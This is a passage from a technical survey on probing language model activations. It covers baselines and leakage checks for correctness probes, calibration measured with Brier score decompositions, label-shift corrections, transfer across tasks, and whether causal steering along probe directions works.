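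The Mess3 experiment has different controls. Error fell during training, so the architecture alone can't explain the final accuracy, and the held-out and shuffled tests make overfitting unlikely. But none of these controls compares the activations with the input symbols. Training could have improved the fit just by making recent symbols easier to read from the activations. A linear probe could then approximate the correct belief by adding up one correction per symbol, as in the constrained formula that Piotrowski and colleagues derived. A probe on the raw symbols would show how much of the published fit goes beyond this approximation.

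The last four symbols would probably be a weaker baseline on Mess3 than in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, because information about Mess3's hidden state fades by only 15% per step, leaving about half after four steps. Ray and colleagues studied a mixture of two Mess3 sources, where evidence has to accumulate for even longer because identifying the source takes many symbols. Their trained network had a large advantage over an untrained one. These results fit the idea that untrained networks do well when a few recent symbols nearly determine the belief, but the experiments also differ in other ways, and nobody has varied the length of memory alone.

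Even if a probe does clearly better on a trained network than on an untrained one, that doesn't show that the task required the decoded property. Belinkov describes a stricter control in which researchers train a network on data where the property never varies, so the property can't help with the task. Probes could still sometimes predict the property from such networks. The second student that Jerpelea trained, on text whose hidden variable did not move around a ring, is a similar control.

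### Hard questions and telltale wording

A model's chance of being right depends heavily on the question, and the wording of a question often shows how hard it is. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested how much a correctness probe adds to what can be predicted from the wording alone. The tests were mainly on Qwen3-1.7B, an open-weight model, and the probe used the activation at the last token of the prompt.

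Many test sets mix easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ends. Nearly all the model's correct answers are then about the older events, so a probe can predict correctness by detecting a recent year in the question. Kazei therefore wrote a set of 784 questions that also includes obscure older facts, such as who won a particular acting award at the 1968 ceremony. The model had probably seen these older facts in training but still got about two thirds of them wrong.

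Kazei compared the probe with four classifiers that did not use the activations. The simplest counted the words in the question. The others used features such as the question's year, length and subject, and one also used its category (well known, obscure or too recent). In predicting correctness, the probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers over all questions and 3.0 points more accurate on questions about the period before the cutoff, but 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure questions alone. These differences are smaller than the typical variation of 3.1 to 6.3 points between splits of the data. Kazei also reported the best of 29 layers, which slightly favored the probe. The advantage over all questions persisted when Kazei repeated the comparison on balanced subsamples, but the differences within the narrower groups could not be distinguished from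 zero.

The probe did better at predicting whether the model would refuse a question or confabulate (confidently give a wrong answer). It beat the best text classifier by 7.4 points, and by 9.6 points on the questions about recent events, which include all the refusals. Kazei argues that some difference like this is expected because the network itself determines whether the model refuses, so it must represent that somewhere, whereas correctness also depends on facts about the world that the network may not represent.

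But this probe seems largely to detect the first word of the reply, which the network is about to produce at the last token of the prompt, and it may not be detecting ignorance. Nearly all the refusals began with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the ten tokens most favoured by the probe's direction were all forms of the word "as". Pushing the activations far enough in this direction made almost every reply open in the same way, but only about 30% of the wrong answers became refusals.

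The results for correctness do not hold for every model. On two standard sets of trivia questions, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the best text classifier by 21 to 25 points. On the set where Kazei compared all three models, the advantage was 24.9 points for Llama, 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B, so size does not explain the difference. Kazei suggests that training might, though this is a guess with so few model families. Meta trained its Llama 3 models to refuse questions that they had confidently answered wrongly, and the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage.

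Kazei also notes that most studies of correctness probes don't compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the question's text. Without that comparison, readers can't tell from the probes' scores how much the activations add. If the text classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence of self-knowledge. The network could still have self-knowledge, because it and the classifier can arrive at the same estimate separately.

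### Two attempts at the same question

Researchers can remove differences in question difficulty by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Kirin did this with a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro, using synthetic logic puzzles in which the model decides whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The model answered each puzzle four times. The probe read the average activation over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin left out attempts in which the model had already stated an answer by then.

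When the comparison mixed answers to different puzzles, the probe at first had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's log-probabilities for the 48 tokens. Kirin then wrote 1,164 new puzzles and added facts about each puzzle to the baseline, such as the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. This baseline reached 0.681, almost the same as the activations at 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, an improvement of 0.053 over the baseline, with a confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Most of the probe's apparent advantage had come from comparing it with a baseline that ignored puzzle difficulty.

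However, given a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same puzzle, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time (confidence interval 64% to 83%). The baseline did so 52% of the time, as expected if its scores reflect little beyond difficulty. The test had only 73 pairs, but the result was similar when Kirin used all 237 available pairs. The probe had therefore detected something about the particular attempt.

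That information was also visible in the text. A simple classifier that counted words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens picked the right attempt 75% of the time. Kirin found a likely reason, which is that the wrong attempt gave its final answer earlier than the right one in 78% of the pairs. The probe was correct for 76% of these pairs, but for only 52% of the rest. It seems to have picked up signs, also visible in the text, that the model would answer early. On the first set of puzzles, the probe did somewhat better than text classifiers at comparing attempts, so the activations may contain a little more information than the text.

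The result has not carried over to other settings so far. On school mathematics problems, the probe ranked the correct attempt higher in 53% of pairs. On an earlier version of the same model, it did so in 57%. Both confidence intervals included 50%.

Kirin also found a mistake that can make a baseline look useless. Earlier versions of the work joined a few baseline features to 24,576 activation values and compressed everything together, keeping only the main directions of variation. In one case, the baseline features got about 0.01% of the weight, so the combined probe scored the same as a probe on the activations alone, whatever the baseline features contained. Kirin fixed this by compressing only the activations and adding the baseline features afterwards.

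### Answers and questions that leak into the test

A probe applied to a model's reasoning may succeed because the reasoning already states the answer. In an earlier test on the logic puzzles, Kirin cut each response just before the line headed "FINAL ANSWER" and treated the result as a prediction made before the answer. A later check showed that 56% of the responses had stated the correct conclusion above that line, so the probe could have been evaluating a stated answer rather than predicting one. Sarfati and colleagues found the same problem in their reasoning traces.

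Trying to prevent leakage can create a new leak. On the mathematics problems, Kirin cut the text off where the correct number first appeared, so that the probe would never see it. But a correct solution has to contain that number and a wrong one may not, so the cut-off point depended on whether the solution was correct. A probe could then have predicted correctness partly from the length of the text. For the later tests, Kirin chose the cut-off without looking at the labels and read a sample of the shortened responses to confirm that none stated an answer.

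A limit on response length can also distort the labels. When a model could generate at most 224 new tokens, 60.6% of its solutions to a set of mathematics problems counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the solutions that gave a readable answer were correct. Many of the solutions marked wrong under the shorter limit were unfinished, so a probe trained on those labels would partly learn to predict which solutions are long.

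Leakage between the training and test data is easy to overlook when each question has several answers. Suppose a researcher samples four answers to every question and puts a random 80% of all the answers in the training set. About 99% of the test answers then have at least one other answer to the same question in the training set. If the model always gets some questions right and others wrong, the probe can predict which answers are correct just by recognising the question. Kirin reports that an earlier paper on Ouro had inflated results because it split rows at random when several came from the same source. Keeping all the answers to a question on the same side of the split prevents this. Nadaf took the same precaution with objects and words that each appeared in eight differently worded prompts. Confidence intervals also need to account for this grouping, since four answers to one question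 provide less evidence than answers to four separate questions.

The earlier Ouro paper also compared pairs of answers incorrectly. The two answers were in random order during training, but the better one always came first in the test. A probe that simply picked the first answer would have looked accurate. Scoring each pair in both orders removes the problem.

### A checklist for probe results

- **Split the data by question, word or source.** Otherwise the probe can recognise test items from training and recall their labels.
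- **Fit the same probe to random labels.** A high score there exposes memorisation, a faulty procedure or a wrong assumption about chance.
- **Score a guess that ignores the input.** This exposes a probe that has learned only which labels are common.
- **Run the probe on an untrained network of the same design.** This exposes information that the architecture passes along without any learning.
- **Predict the target from the input alone.** For beliefs, this means recent symbols, and for correctness, the question's wording and difficulty. It exposes a probe that reads off what the input already shows.
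- **Compare right and wrong answers to the same question.** This exposes a probe that recognises hard questions but can't tell a good attempt from a bad one.
- **Give a text classifier everything the model has written so far.** This exposes a signal that a reader could get without access to the activations.
- **Choose where to cut the text without using the labels, then read some of the results.** This exposes answers stated early and cuts that depend on correctness.

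## Are a probe's probabilities calibrated, and do they stay so on new data?

A correctness probe that passes these checks can still give probabilities that are too high or too low. Such errors matter when deciding whether an answer is safe to act on, because that requires weighing the chance of a mistake against the harm it would do. They hardly matter when choosing which answers to check first, since a good ranking is enough for that.

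### Splitting the Brier score

ECE alone can't identify the most useful confidence signal, since it ignores how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and separation, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it into parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

To compute the three terms, group the answers by the probability they received. Let pₖ be the probability given to group k, oₖ the fraction of that group that is right, wₖ the group's share of all answers, and o the fraction of all answers that are right. Then

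- reliability = Σ wₖ(pₖ − oₖ)²
- resolution = Σ wₖ(oₖ − o)²
- uncertainty = o(1 − o)

Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the groups, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right (the base rate), so no confidence signal can change it.

Suppose a model gets half of its questions right. Forecaster A gives every answer a 0.5 probability of being right. Forecaster B gives half of the answers a probability of 0.9, and 80% of these are right. It gives the other half 0.1, and 20% of these are right.

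| | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Forecaster B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Forecaster B is more useful despite its worse ECE. A user who acts only on the answers B rates at 0.9 will be right 80% of the time, while A gives no way to choose between answers. B is also easily corrected by replacing 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.1 with 0.2, which lowers its Brier score to 0.16. No relabelling can improve A.

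The Brier score is hard to compare between tasks because it depends on the base rate. If a model is right 95% of the time, assigning every answer a probability of 0.95 scores 0.0475, which looks excellent. The Brier skill score corrects for this by measuring the improvement over always guessing the base rate o, as 1 − (Brier score)/(o(1 − o)). Forecaster A has a skill of 0 and forecaster B a skill of 0.32.

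Low ECE without skill also occurs in practice. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) compares ways of predicting which lines need editing in programs written by GPT-4o. Gros and Devanbu looked for the smallest edit that would make each faulty program pass its tests, and the predictions were about which lines that edit would change. One signal was the lowest probability that GPT-4o gave to any token in the line. Its ECE was 0.29 and its skill was −0.34, worse than a constant guess. Rescaling it with two fitted numbers lowered the ECE to 0.01 but raised the skill only to 0.03. Nearly all the rescaled values were close to the overall share of correct lines, as with forecaster A, which Gros and Devanbu call bucket collapse.

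### A pre-registered audit of three signals

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) used this split to compare stated confidence, a linear probe and agreement among sampled answers. They pre-registered the study, fixing their hypotheses and the criteria for passing them before they saw the results. They tested five open-weight Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions and three sets of mathematics problems. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set, which they call cells, had 500 questions, 100 of them for testing.

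The probe's input was the activation at the last token of the prompt. Ghosh and colleagues trained it to predict whether ten sampled answers would differ in meaning more than is typical for the cell, so its target was semantic entropy rather than correctness. They then calibrated the signals within each cell. All three signals were available for 842 test questions from ten cells, and the models answered 28% of these correctly.

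| Signal | ECE, 10 bins | ECE, 15 bins | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the best ECE but the worst Brier score. In nine of the ten cells, it never rose above 0.5 after calibration because it stayed close to the cell's average accuracy. Agreement among ten sampled answers had the worst ECE but twice the resolution of stated confidence. The probe's resolution was almost as high without any sampling. The probe's ECE was nearly equal to that of stated confidence with 10 bins but clearly worse with 15, so the comparison also depends on the number of bins.

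Even the resolution of stated confidence may overstate how informative it is about individual answers. A signal that gave every question its cell's average accuracy would have some resolution across the ten cells, but it could not separate right answers from wrong ones within any of them. The correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.086 before calibration to 0.83 afterwards, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between cells.

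Agreement among samples was predicted to be the best calibrated signal, followed by the probe and then stated confidence. The prediction failed because the expected calibration errors (ECEs) of the three signals, measured on all the available test questions, were between 0.036 and 0.043 and could not be told apart.

A second prediction, that a model's stated confidence would be stable across formats, also failed. Each model gave its confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and passing scored zero. Ghosh and colleagues required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between every two formats, but they found 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and passing, and −0.07 between numbers and passing.

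The correlations are low partly because 87% of the stated confidences were 90 or higher, so they varied little. But the models' responses were also inconsistent across formats. Under the scoring rule, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, yet the models declined to answer 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of at least 90. A calibration result for stated confidence therefore applies only to the format used to elicit it.

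The audit also tested how early in the network the probe starts to work. Ghosh and colleagues fitted probes at 21 depths and looked for the first at which the AUROC was at least 0.65 both there and at the next depth. On average, this was about 7% of the way through the layers for factual questions and 28% for mathematics. In nine of the 11 cells with factual questions and a valid probe, the probe at that early layer did not beat a text classifier that used only the words of the question, so the result may not mean that the models check almost immediately whether they know a fact. At their best layers the probes beat the classifier in all 11 cells, by 0.04 to 0.13. This is partly because a cell counted as valid only if the probe beat the classifier at some depth.

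The difference between facts and mathematics is less secure than the other results. The pre-registered test used five depths and gave only marginal support, and the researchers designed the 21-depth version after seeing that result. Most of the difference also came from one set of school mathematics problems.

### The forecasting study

In the forecasting study by Sarfati and colleagues, the probe was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence (an expected calibration error of 0.044 against 0.093) but no better at ranking forecasts. The model's stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 0.5, but forecasts stated at 0.75 were right only 44% of the time. The pooling method affected the probe's calibration more than its ranking. Attention probes were persistently overconfident, so the researchers chose a covariance probe, which did not have this problem.

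The probe was also tested on questions from two news sources whose themes and formats differed from the training data. On sports questions, the ECE was 0.064 for the probe and 0.089 for stated confidence. On questions based on Al Jazeera's reporting, it was 0.140 for the probe and 0.178 for stated confidence. The probe was still better calibrated than stated confidence, but its error on the Al Jazeera questions was more than three times as large as on the original test set.

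In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues tested whether a probe's score follows the evidence in the prompt. They removed one news article at a time from the prompts of 354 questions, and separately added a misleading article to each of 489 questions. They then compared the shift in the model's stated probability with the shift in the score of a different probe, an attention probe from a neighbouring layer. Across 1,792 changes, the sizes of the two shifts had a rank correlation of 0.57, and the shifts went in the same direction 84% of the time. In 107 cases, removing an article clearly moved the stated probability, but the written reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. The probe's score moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 79% of these cases.

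The probe therefore does more than assign each question a fixed difficulty. But the experiment compares the probe with the model's stated probability, which is itself miscalibrated, so it doesn't show whether the probe's score moved by the right amount, as a test of calibration would.

### What a fair comparison would recalibrate

The comparison of 0.044 with 0.093 gives the probe an advantage. Sarfati and colleagues fitted the probe to thousands of forecasts labelled right or wrong, and took the stated confidence as the model gave it. A fairer comparison would use the same labels to correct the stated confidence too. The usual method is Platt scaling, which replaces each confidence p with

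σ(a · log(p/(1 − p)) + b),

where σ is the logistic function and a and b are two numbers fitted to labelled answers. Isotonic regression is more flexible and fits the best staircase that never goes down. Neither method can do much for the ranking. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted Platt scaling to stated confidence for 22 combinations of model and task, and a was positive every time, so the order of the answers never changed.

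Such a correction would turn the forecaster's 0.93 into about 0.70 and its 0.75 into about 0.44. The stated confidence already ranks answers as well as the probe does, so the correction would probably remove most of the probe's advantage. Sarfati and colleagues also tested two GLM models. On the smaller model, the ECE was 0.054 for the probe and 0.287 for stated confidence; on the larger, it was 0.102 and 0.255. Recalibration would probably shrink these gaps too, but the probes would keep any advantage they have in ranking.

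Studies that did recalibrate the competing signals found smaller differences:

- On competition mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. With isotonic regression, its stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The probe still had the higher AUROC, at 0.929 compared with 0.865 for the best other signal.
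- In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Platt scaling brought four signals based on the model's outputs to ECEs between 0.016 and 0.037, generally lower than those of the rescaled probes. A linear probe kept the best Brier score.
- For the lines of code written by GPT-4o, Gros and Devanbu report a skill of −0.18 for a model's stated confidence and 0.16 for a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model. After Platt scaling the figures were 0.17 and 0.22.

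In the third case, scaling closed most of the gap. The probe read the activations of a Qwen model that had been given GPT-4o's code, since GPT-4o's own activations are not public. Its success therefore shows that errors can be predicted from the code, but not that GPT-4o represents its own uncertainty. Even when the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the code itself, a probe on a 0.5-billion-parameter model had nearly the same skill as a probe on the model that wrote it (0.31 and 0.33 after scaling).

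Much of the calibration advantage that studies report for probes therefore comes from the labelled data, not the activations. An uncorrected comparison is still useful to a user who has no labelled answers. But that user couldn't fit a probe either and would have to use one trained on other data, which works only if the probe stays calibrated on the user's data.

### Probes for models that judge

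Developers often use one language model to judge which of two answers from other models is better. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained linear probes to predict whether such a verdict is right. They trained each probe on 4,000 verdicts, using the last token's activation in a middle layer as the input and the Brier score as the loss. The prompt asked the judge to express any doubts in its reasoning, so the probe could also pick up hedging in the text.

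The probes were well calibrated on new comparisons from the same datasets. For six judges with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the probes' ECE on questions with objectively right answers was between 0.018 and 0.075, lower than that of stated confidence in every case. The probes also had lower ECE than stated confidence for all six judges on JudgeBench, a separate and difficult test. On Llama 70B, the ECE there was 0.077 for the probe and 0.145 for stated confidence.

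But the probes hardly improved the ranking. Their AUROC on JudgeBench ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. For Llama 70B it was 0.581, compared with 0.580 for stated confidence. For Llama 8B, the weakest judge, it was 0.52, so the probe was close to forecaster A. A user could tell from its scores that the judge is often wrong, but not which verdicts are wrong.

Radharapu and colleagues argue for the Brier score as a training loss because it gave better calibration than cross-entropy. On Llama 70B, the ECE for questions with objective answers was 0.037 with the Brier loss and 0.150 with cross-entropy. In theory, both losses are minimized by the true probability of being right, so the difference must come from how training approaches that solution. Overfitting is a likely cause, since a probe on a large model has more weights than the 4,000 training examples. Cross-entropy can also produce well-calibrated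 probes, as Sarfati and colleagues found when they kept the version with the lowest loss on validation data.

### Why a changed base rate breaks calibration

The judge probes were poorly calibrated on RewardBench, an easier test. J1-Llama-8B, a model fine-tuned for judging, was right on 84% of the benchmark's comparisons, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.007, compared with 0.190 for the probe. Radharapu and colleagues call their probes conservative and suggest this is desirable where mistakes are serious. A simpler explanation for the probes' low confidence is that the judge was right on only about 60% of the data used to train the probe.

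A probe's probability combines two things: how typical the activation is of right answers compared with wrong ones, and how common right answers were in the training data. Suppose that right answers produce the same kinds of activations on the new task as before, that wrong answers do too, and that only their proportions differ. This situation is called label shift. Bayes' rule then gives the correct new probability in terms of the odds, p/(1 − p):

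new odds = old odds × [π₂/(1 − π₂)] ÷ [π₁/(1 − π₁)],

where π₁ is the accuracy on the training data and π₂ the accuracy on the new data. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives an adjustment of this kind for medical classifiers. If accuracy rises from 60% to 84%, the factor is 5.25/1.5 = 3.5. A probe output of 0.5 should then become 0.78, and an output of 0.65 should become 0.87.

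*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that even a perfect predictor for the original data needs this correction, so the error isn't due to a badly trained probe. For a linear probe, the correction only adds the logarithm of the factor, here 1.25, to the constant c, so the weights and the AUROC stay the same. But it requires knowing the model's accuracy on the new data, which usually means labelling some of it.

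J1-Llama-8B's stated confidence probably looked well calibrated on RewardBench by luck. On JudgeBench, the same model was right 55% of the time and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.263. We would expect both results from a judge whose stated confidence averages about 0.8 to 0.85 on any test and happened to match its accuracy on RewardBench.

### Training a probe when the model is seldom wrong

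The error goes in the other direction if the new questions are harder than the old ones, as when Hager and colleagues trained probes on easy questions and tested them on GPQA. To correct for the base rate, they would have needed hard questions with known answers, which they assume are unavailable.

Hager and colleagues tried a second way of damaging the copy of the model to which they fitted the probe. Instead of using dropout, the random zeroing of attention values described earlier, they trained the copy to do worse on a set of easy science questions, a method called unlearning. They also had to set the amount of damage without using hard questions, so for both methods they chose the amount that made the probe's predictions on easy questions vary the most.

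The tests covered three models on two hard test sets, with one probe before the answer and one after, for 12 cases in total. Dropout improved the Brier score in 11 cases and unlearning in 10. Most of the gain came from calibration. For the probe that read Llama-3.1-8B after its answer, dropout lowered the ECE on GPQA from 0.551 to 0.179, but it also lowered the AUROC from 0.685 to 0.624. Across all 12 cases, dropout lowered the AUROC in six, and unlearning raised it in only four.

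So the damage mainly made the probes less confident, much as a base-rate correction would. On easy questions that the models got right more than 90% of the time, dropout raised the ECE in five of six cases, once from 0.008 to 0.181. Unlearning was usually safer on these questions. On GPQA, a hard test, no probe for any of the three models had a better Brier skill score than a constant prediction equal to the model's actual accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, also hard, the best probes for two of the three models beat that baseline by a small margin.

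### Transfer across tasks

A base-rate correction assumes that the probe's scores for right answers, and for wrong ones, have the same distribution on the new task as on the old. If they don't, the ranking gets worse too, and rescaling can't restore it. Gros and Devanbu observed this when they trained probes on three of their four programming datasets and tested them on the fourth. For GPT-4o's code, the 7-billion-parameter model's probe had an AUROC of 0.78 when all four datasets were in the training data, and between 0.55 and 0.65 on a dataset left out of training. Its skill was negative on all four held-out datasets. Platt scaling with examples from the new dataset reduced the ECE to 0.02 or less, but raised the skill to at most 0.06.

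Part of the higher score may come from recognising which dataset a line came from, rather than from assessing the line itself. GPT-4o solved 85% of the problems in one of the datasets and 24% in another, so recognising the dataset could improve a probe's skill on the mixture but would not help within a single dataset.

Probes lose less performance when the new data differs less from the training data. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical questions in textbook style and tested them on three other writing styles. AUROC fell by 0.095 on average. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes generalized reasonably well to new datasets within a domain, particularly in mathematics, but not consistently across domains, such as from factual questions to mathematics.

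Transfer can also work in only one direction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* trained probes to predict the verdict a model reaches when it checks its own answer. A probe trained on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, had an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia questions, close to the 0.986 of a probe trained on trivia. The trivia probe scored only 0.587 on MNLI. Successful transfer from one task to another therefore doesn't establish that both use one general signal.

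*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) helps explain why transfer fails. Probes trained only on its main dataset, TruthfulQA, had AUROCs from 0.39 (worse than chance) to 0.66 on three other datasets. But when new probes were fitted to each of those datasets, most scored well above chance. The activations contained the information for every dataset, but in different directions. Training on three datasets together and testing on a fourth raised the AUROC by 0.23 to 0.42 for the three instruction-tuned models with published details, and by 0.05 or less for older GPT-2 models.

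How well a probe transfers to new data depends on the model as well as the training data. Kazei moved probes between three sets of factual questions without refitting them. On Llama 3.2 3B, the probes kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common label, but on Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B the advantage collapsed. A probe trained on another task may work on one model and fail on another of similar size, and finding out which has happened requires labelled answers from the new task.

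## Does the network use what the probe reads?

A probe can be accurate, well calibrated and far better than its baselines even if the network doesn't use the information the probe reads. Information can end up in an activation as a by-product of another computation, and later layers may not use it. The network may also hold the same quantity in several places and base its output on one that the probe doesn't read. To test whether the network uses what the probe reads, researchers intervene on the activation during a run, changing it so that the probe would read a different value, and check what happens to the output.

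The intervention has to move the output to the value that the new belief implies, not just change it. On Mess3, the formula given earlier, 0.114 + 0.659 × (the current probability of state A), gives the exact probability that the next symbol is A. An intervention that raises the probability of state A from 0.2 to 0.8 should therefore raise the predicted probability of symbol A from 0.25 to 0.64. Emneby and colleagues call a probe intervention-faithful to the extent that the output matches the implied value. They measure failure by the intervention loss, the average squared difference between the output after the intervention and the implied value.

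*Unsure but Certain* (2026) reports an effect that fails this test. It studies diffusion language models, which fill in a passage over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. Adding a correctness probe's direction to the activations had a small but reliable effect, opposite to that of random directions of the same size. But pushing towards "correct" made the model less likely to endorse its own answer and did not change the probability of the right answer. The direction therefore affects the output, but not in the way a correctness signal should.

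### How a probe can pick a direction the network ignores

The fitting method can determine whether a probe passes the test. Emneby and colleagues show this for ridge regression, linear regression with an L2 penalty on the weights.

Their derivation uses the principal directions of the activations, which are the perpendicular directions that principal component analysis finds. The activations' coordinates along these directions are uncorrelated, so we can work out the weight on each direction separately. For one direction, let zⱼ be the coordinate of example j and fⱼ its target, both measured from their averages. The best weight w minimises

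Σ (wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σzⱼ² + λ) = Σzⱼfⱼ. Dividing by the number of examples, n, then gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n),

where the variance is that of the activations along the direction, and the covariance is between the coordinate and the target.

Suppose a faint direction has a variance of 0.000001 and a covariance of 0.00001 with the target, while a strong direction has a variance of 5 and a covariance of 1. Without a penalty, the faint direction gets a weight of 10 and the strong one gets 0.2. If λ/n is 0.01, the faint direction's weight falls to about 0.001, while the strong one's stays at almost 0.2.

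This makes a large difference to steering. The smallest change that raises the unpenalised probe's reading by 1 is a shift of about 0.1 along the faint direction and 0.002 along the strong one. Activations typically vary by about 2.2 along the strong direction, so a network that relies on that direction would hardly respond to so small a shift. Raising the penalised probe's reading by 1 takes a shift of about 5 along the strong direction, which is large enough for such a network to respond.

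The faint direction can get a large weight even if it is unrelated to the target. In a sample of n examples, an unrelated direction still has a chance covariance with the target of about σᵥσ_f/√n, where σᵥ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the coordinate and the target. Without a penalty, the weight is this covariance divided by the variance, σᵥ², or about σ_f/(σᵥ√n), which grows without limit as σᵥ shrinks. With a penalty, the weight goes to zero instead. Under a heavy penalty, the weights become proportional to the covariance, so a high-variance direction gets no weight if it is unrelated to the target.

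### The Mess3 network under intervention

Emneby and colleagues tested this on the transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained on Mess3. They ran every sequence of one to eight symbols through it and fitted probes to the activations at the final normalisation step. They then steered the network from three starting beliefs towards 496 target beliefs spread over the triangle. For comparison, they used distributed alignment search to look for the plane in which swapping activations changes the output correctly, regardless of what could be decoded from it.

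| | Decoding error | Intervention loss | Variance | Angle to the causally fitted plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Probe with a penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Causally fitted plane | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |

The unpenalised probe decodes the belief about 40 times more accurately than the penalised one, but steering with it has virtually no effect. Its plane is almost perpendicular to the causally fitted one. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounts for 91.5% of the probe's squared weight, and variation that small may be little more than rounding error. Sampling can't have produced the covariance by chance, because the data contained every sequence up to the maximum length. Emneby and colleagues leave the source of the covariance open.

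Testing on held-out data did not reveal the problem either. When they fitted the probes on 80% of the sequences and scored them on the rest, the unpenalised probe had a lower error than the penalised probe (0.0004 against 0.0049) but still had no effect on the output.

Shai and colleagues' finding that a linear map can recover the belief from this network still holds. But they fitted their map without a penalty, so the network probably makes little use of the plane in which they displayed the fractal. The penalised probe provides evidence, which the original study lacked, that the network uses a less exact version of the belief. The probe's reconstruction of the triangle is visibly distorted, and the experiment does not show that the fine detail of the fractal affects the predictions.

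The intervention's location also limits what it can show. Little more than the output matrix comes after the final normalisation step. The softmax depends only on the differences between the three symbols' scores, so only about two of the 64 dimensions can affect the prediction at this point. These dimensions supply logarithms of probabilities, which may explain the distortion. Activations at the end of the network don't feed into later positions, so steering there can test how the network turns an activation into a prediction, but not whether it updates one belief into the next. The best evidence about updating on Mess3 still comes from Piotrowski and colleagues, whose fractals lie in the directions of largest variance, so low-variance directions can't have produced them.

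The same problem appeared in Llama-2-7B, with people's birth years as the target. The prompts ended with "was born in 19", and the researchers replaced one person's coordinate along the probe's direction with another's. This should have moved the model's predicted decade to the second person's. The average squared error was 13.7 squared decades with or without the unpenalised probe's intervention. It fell to 7.1 with the penalised probe and to 6.4 with the causally fitted direction. This time the problem could be detected from held-out data, because the unpenalised probe's decoding error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new examples.

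Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty that gives the lowest intervention loss, even if the probe decodes less accurately. They chose their own penalised probes this way, so some of the probes' success comes from selection, though each candidate was fitted only to decode. The derivation applies to regression on numerical targets but not to logistic regression, which most correctness probes use.

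### Why a failed intervention proves little

Steering can fail even if the network uses the quantity. In the number experiments by Sarfati and colleagues, steering along the difference between two probes' directions distorted the prediction, because the beliefs lie along a curve. Steering gradually through a family of probes, each suited to a short stretch of the curve, kept the predicted spread about right for means between 300 and 500.

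An intervention can also fail because it comes too late in the network. In the flight task, Tsvilodub and colleagues could still decode the user's preferences from the upper layers of the model trained on the Bayesian assistant, but editing them there had no effect on the recommendation beyond chance. Editing them in the middle layers did change the recommendation, while a random vector of the same size barely changed it. Presumably, later positions had already received the information in earlier layers.

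Instead of steering, many researchers remove each activation's component along the probe's direction and measure how well the network still does its task. They conclude that the network needed the information the probe reads if performance drops, and that it didn't if performance holds. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that neither conclusion follows, because deleting one direction usually leaves the information in place.

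Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, both equal to y, and the probe reads the first. Deleting the probe's direction sets the first number to zero, but a new probe can still read y from the second. The network's performance then falls if it was using the first number, even though y is still available, and stays the same if it was using the second, even though the network depends on y.

Jiang trained small transformers and recurrent networks on tasks that require tracking a state, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Jiang then deleted the probe's direction from the activations and fitted a new probe to what was left. In 58 of 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

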